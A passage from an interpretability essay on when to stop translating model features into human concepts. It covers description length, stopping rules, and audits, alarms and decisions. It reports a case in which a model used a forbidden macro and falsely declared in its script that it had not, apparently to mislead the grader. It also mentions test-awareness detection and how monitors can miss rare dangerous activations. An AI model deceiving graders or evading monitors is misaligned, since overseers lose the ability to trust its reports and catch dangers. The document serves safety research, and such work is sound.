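120 / (0.0808 − 0.052) ≈ 4,200 tokens

and the gloss overtakes the label after

(600 − 120) / (0.052 − 0.030) ≈ 22,000 tokens

| Tokens | No label | 120-bit label | 600-bit gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81 bits | 172 bits | 630 bits |
| 10,000 | 808 bits | 640 bits | 900 bits |
| 100,000 | 8,080 bits | 5,320 bits | 3,600 bits |

Where to stop depends on the use. Someone reviewing one short transcript might as well list the places where the feature fired. An auditor with 10,000 tokens to read should write the label and stop there. For a monitor that will process millions of tokens, the gloss is well worth the effort of writing.

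Suppose the researcher then writes a page of exceptions, 3,000 bits long, and the number of bits needed per token of new text falls only from 0.030 to 0.0298. It would take 12 million tokens for the page to give a shorter total than the gloss, and the improvement may be too small to distinguish from chance. This is a good point to stop adding exceptions, even though more than a third of the original 0.0808 bits per token remains unexplained. The translation would be essentially complete if the number had levelled off near zero. Since it levelled off well above that, this way of describing the feature has little more to offer, but a different idea might still work.

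If researchers keep adding detail to an explanation, they end up with a complete record of the model's calculations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this record is accurate but doesn't unify anything, because it treats every input separately. It would also be useless for prediction, since a reader would need a new record for every new text.

The test has a serious weakness for safety work because it counts every token equally. Suppose that ten of the feature's 1,000 activations in 100,000 tokens come just before a dangerous action, and a reader using the gloss predicts none of them. Each missed activation adds about 9 bits, so the ten together add only about 90 bits to a total of 3,600. A gloss that misses every dangerous case could therefore still pass easily. Giving more weight to the tokens that matter would help, if the researcher knows which they are. The reader who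 makes the predictions should also be independent of whoever wrote the description. Otherwise, a description could pass by using a code that only the two of them understand.

### When experts have tried to learn it and failed

If no description works, people may still be able to learn the concept from examples, as the grandmasters apparently did with AlphaZero's concepts. A failed attempt is informative only if the examples were good enough to teach from. Testing them on a weaker network first, as the AlphaZero study did, helps show whether they were. If the network improves and experts don't, the problem is more likely to be the experts or the time they had. If neither improves, the researcher may have chosen a poor unit or poor examples.

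In that study, each player saw too few puzzles per concept for a fall in score to be strong evidence of failure. Convincing evidence would require more puzzles and several experts studying the same concept.

Repeated failure should lower a researcher's confidence gradually. Suppose a feature is as likely as not to have a usable translation, and that if it does, each attempt has a 30 percent chance of finding it. After k failures, the chance that a translation exists is

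0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 1)

which is 14 percent after five failures and 3 percent after ten. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten labels from one language model that reads the same passages each time are closer to one attempt than to ten, whereas a label, a plot against some measured quantity and a course of teaching would count for more. It was a plot that explained the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

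### Whether the use needs a meaning

A researcher can avoid all this work by asking early what the translation is for. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that people who interpret a network may want explanations for different purposes, and the purpose determines how good a translation has to be.

| Use | What a translation must do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses in an audit | Suggest something to check | When another method can take over |
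| Raising an alarm | Help people sort the alarms | When the alarm is reliable and people can sort what it flags |
| Scientific discovery | Let others apply the idea to new cases | When description and teaching have both failed, and only for the time being |
| Justifying a decision | Give those affected a true reason they can dispute | When there is no such reason, in which case the use should stop too |

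A poor translation can be acceptable in an audit because someone will check it. In a training transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. The explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work. An auditor can confirm the macro and the false declaration by reading the script. The motive is harder to confirm, but once the explanation has shown the auditor where to look, refining its wording would add nothing. False details do little harm if nobody relies on them.

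An alarm can work without translation as long as new tasks resemble the ones in the tests. Translation becomes useful when people have to deal with what the alarm flags. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. It was easy to recognise why they were flagged because the alarm was labelled with a concept. If it had been an unlabelled direction in the activations, a reviewer would have seen two ordinary-looking conversations and not known what they had in common.

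Scientists have the most reason to keep translating, since a new concept may be the result they want. A long explanation is also easier to justify in science than in an audit because many people can reuse it. Scientists who stop translating can still use the finding. For example, if an unnamed feature in a biological model predicts which proteins bind together, laboratories can test the predictions while others look for the reason.

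Translations used to justify a decision must meet the strictest standard. Someone refused a loan can't use the information that feature 4,012 was high. They need a reason they can understand, compare with the facts and dispute, and it has to be the reason the system acted on. A plausible but false translation is worse than none, because the person would spend their appeal arguing against something that played no part in the decision. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that progress in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. This suggests that a decision shouldn't depend on a representation that nobody can translate well enough to defend the decision.

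### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A researcher who stops too early may miss a danger. For example, an alarm tested only on deleted files would not catch leaked passwords. Continuing too long wastes time and, more seriously, makes the researcher more likely to settle on a convincing but false label. If a catalogue wrongly labels a feature "formatting of file paths", colleagues will skip it, whereas a blank entry might have made them curious. Supporters of better tools rightly say that later tests can catch a false label, but people have much less reason to run those tests once a label seems satisfactory.

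The trade-off can be written as a rule for whether to make one more attempt. Let p be the chance that it finds a true translation, V the value of having one, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance that it produces a false translation that people believe, and F the harm this would do. Another attempt is worthwhile if

pV > c + qF

In the example of repeated failures, the next attempt has a 4 percent chance of success after five failures and 0.8 percent after ten. If a translation would be worth 100 hours of work and each attempt takes 3 hours, the sixth attempt has an expected value of about 4 hours and may just be justified. The eleventh isn't justified, because its expected value is less than 1 hour.

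When a feature could be dangerous, both the value of translating it correctly and the harm from false reassurance rise. If V is 10,000 hours, even the eleventh attempt is worth about 80 hours before subtracting that harm. But if F is also 10,000 hours and the attempt has a 2 percent chance of producing a believable falsehood, the expected harm is 200 hours, so the attempt does more harm than good. Better checks could cut that chance to 0.2 percent and the expected harm to 20 hours, which would make the attempt worthwhile. None of these numbers can be measured precisely, but the comparison suggests that when the stakes are high, researchers should improve their tests of a translation before producing more translations.

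Both errors also do more harm when researchers have fewer other sources of evidence to rely on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What to leave behind

Failing to translate a representation never proves that it is untranslatable, so a decision to stop should be provisional. The researcher should record enough for someone else to resume the work.

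The record first identifies the representation precisely enough for another researcher to find it, giving the model version, the layer, the tool, and the direction or shape in the activations. Coordinates may mean nothing in a retrained model, so the record also describes the procedure that isolated the representation. It then reports the measured effects, their sizes, the controls, and the kinds of text on which the effects held. Failed labels are also worth recording, along with how each one failed. Kim and colleagues suggest a shared codebook of settled judgments so that reviewers apply the same standards. A similar codebook of failed labels would stop people from repeating them.

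If the representation has effects that matter, the researcher should also leave a monitor for it. For the file-deleting agent, the researcher might record in the entry that raising the representation by a set amount increased deletions from 1 to 9 percent of tasks, while random changes left the rate at 1 percent. The entry might also include the fact that the monitor has been tested only on office software, so that later users know not to trust it elsewhere.

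The record should also state what would lead researchers to resume work on the feature, preferably in terms that leave little room for argument. In the invented example, a researcher might agree to return to it if anyone found a description that brought the loss below 0.02 bits per token on new text. Researchers might also return if an alarm starts firing on a new kind of task, an effect changes size, or someone plans to use the representation in decisions that somebody will have to justify.

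When a new version of the model is released, researchers should re-examine successful translations as well as abandoned ones. In its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, AISI warned that the human-interpretable representations in today's systems are contingent and may not last as the systems develop. A label that was accurate for one version could be false for the next, and the people relying on it would have no reason to check unless the record included a note to do so.
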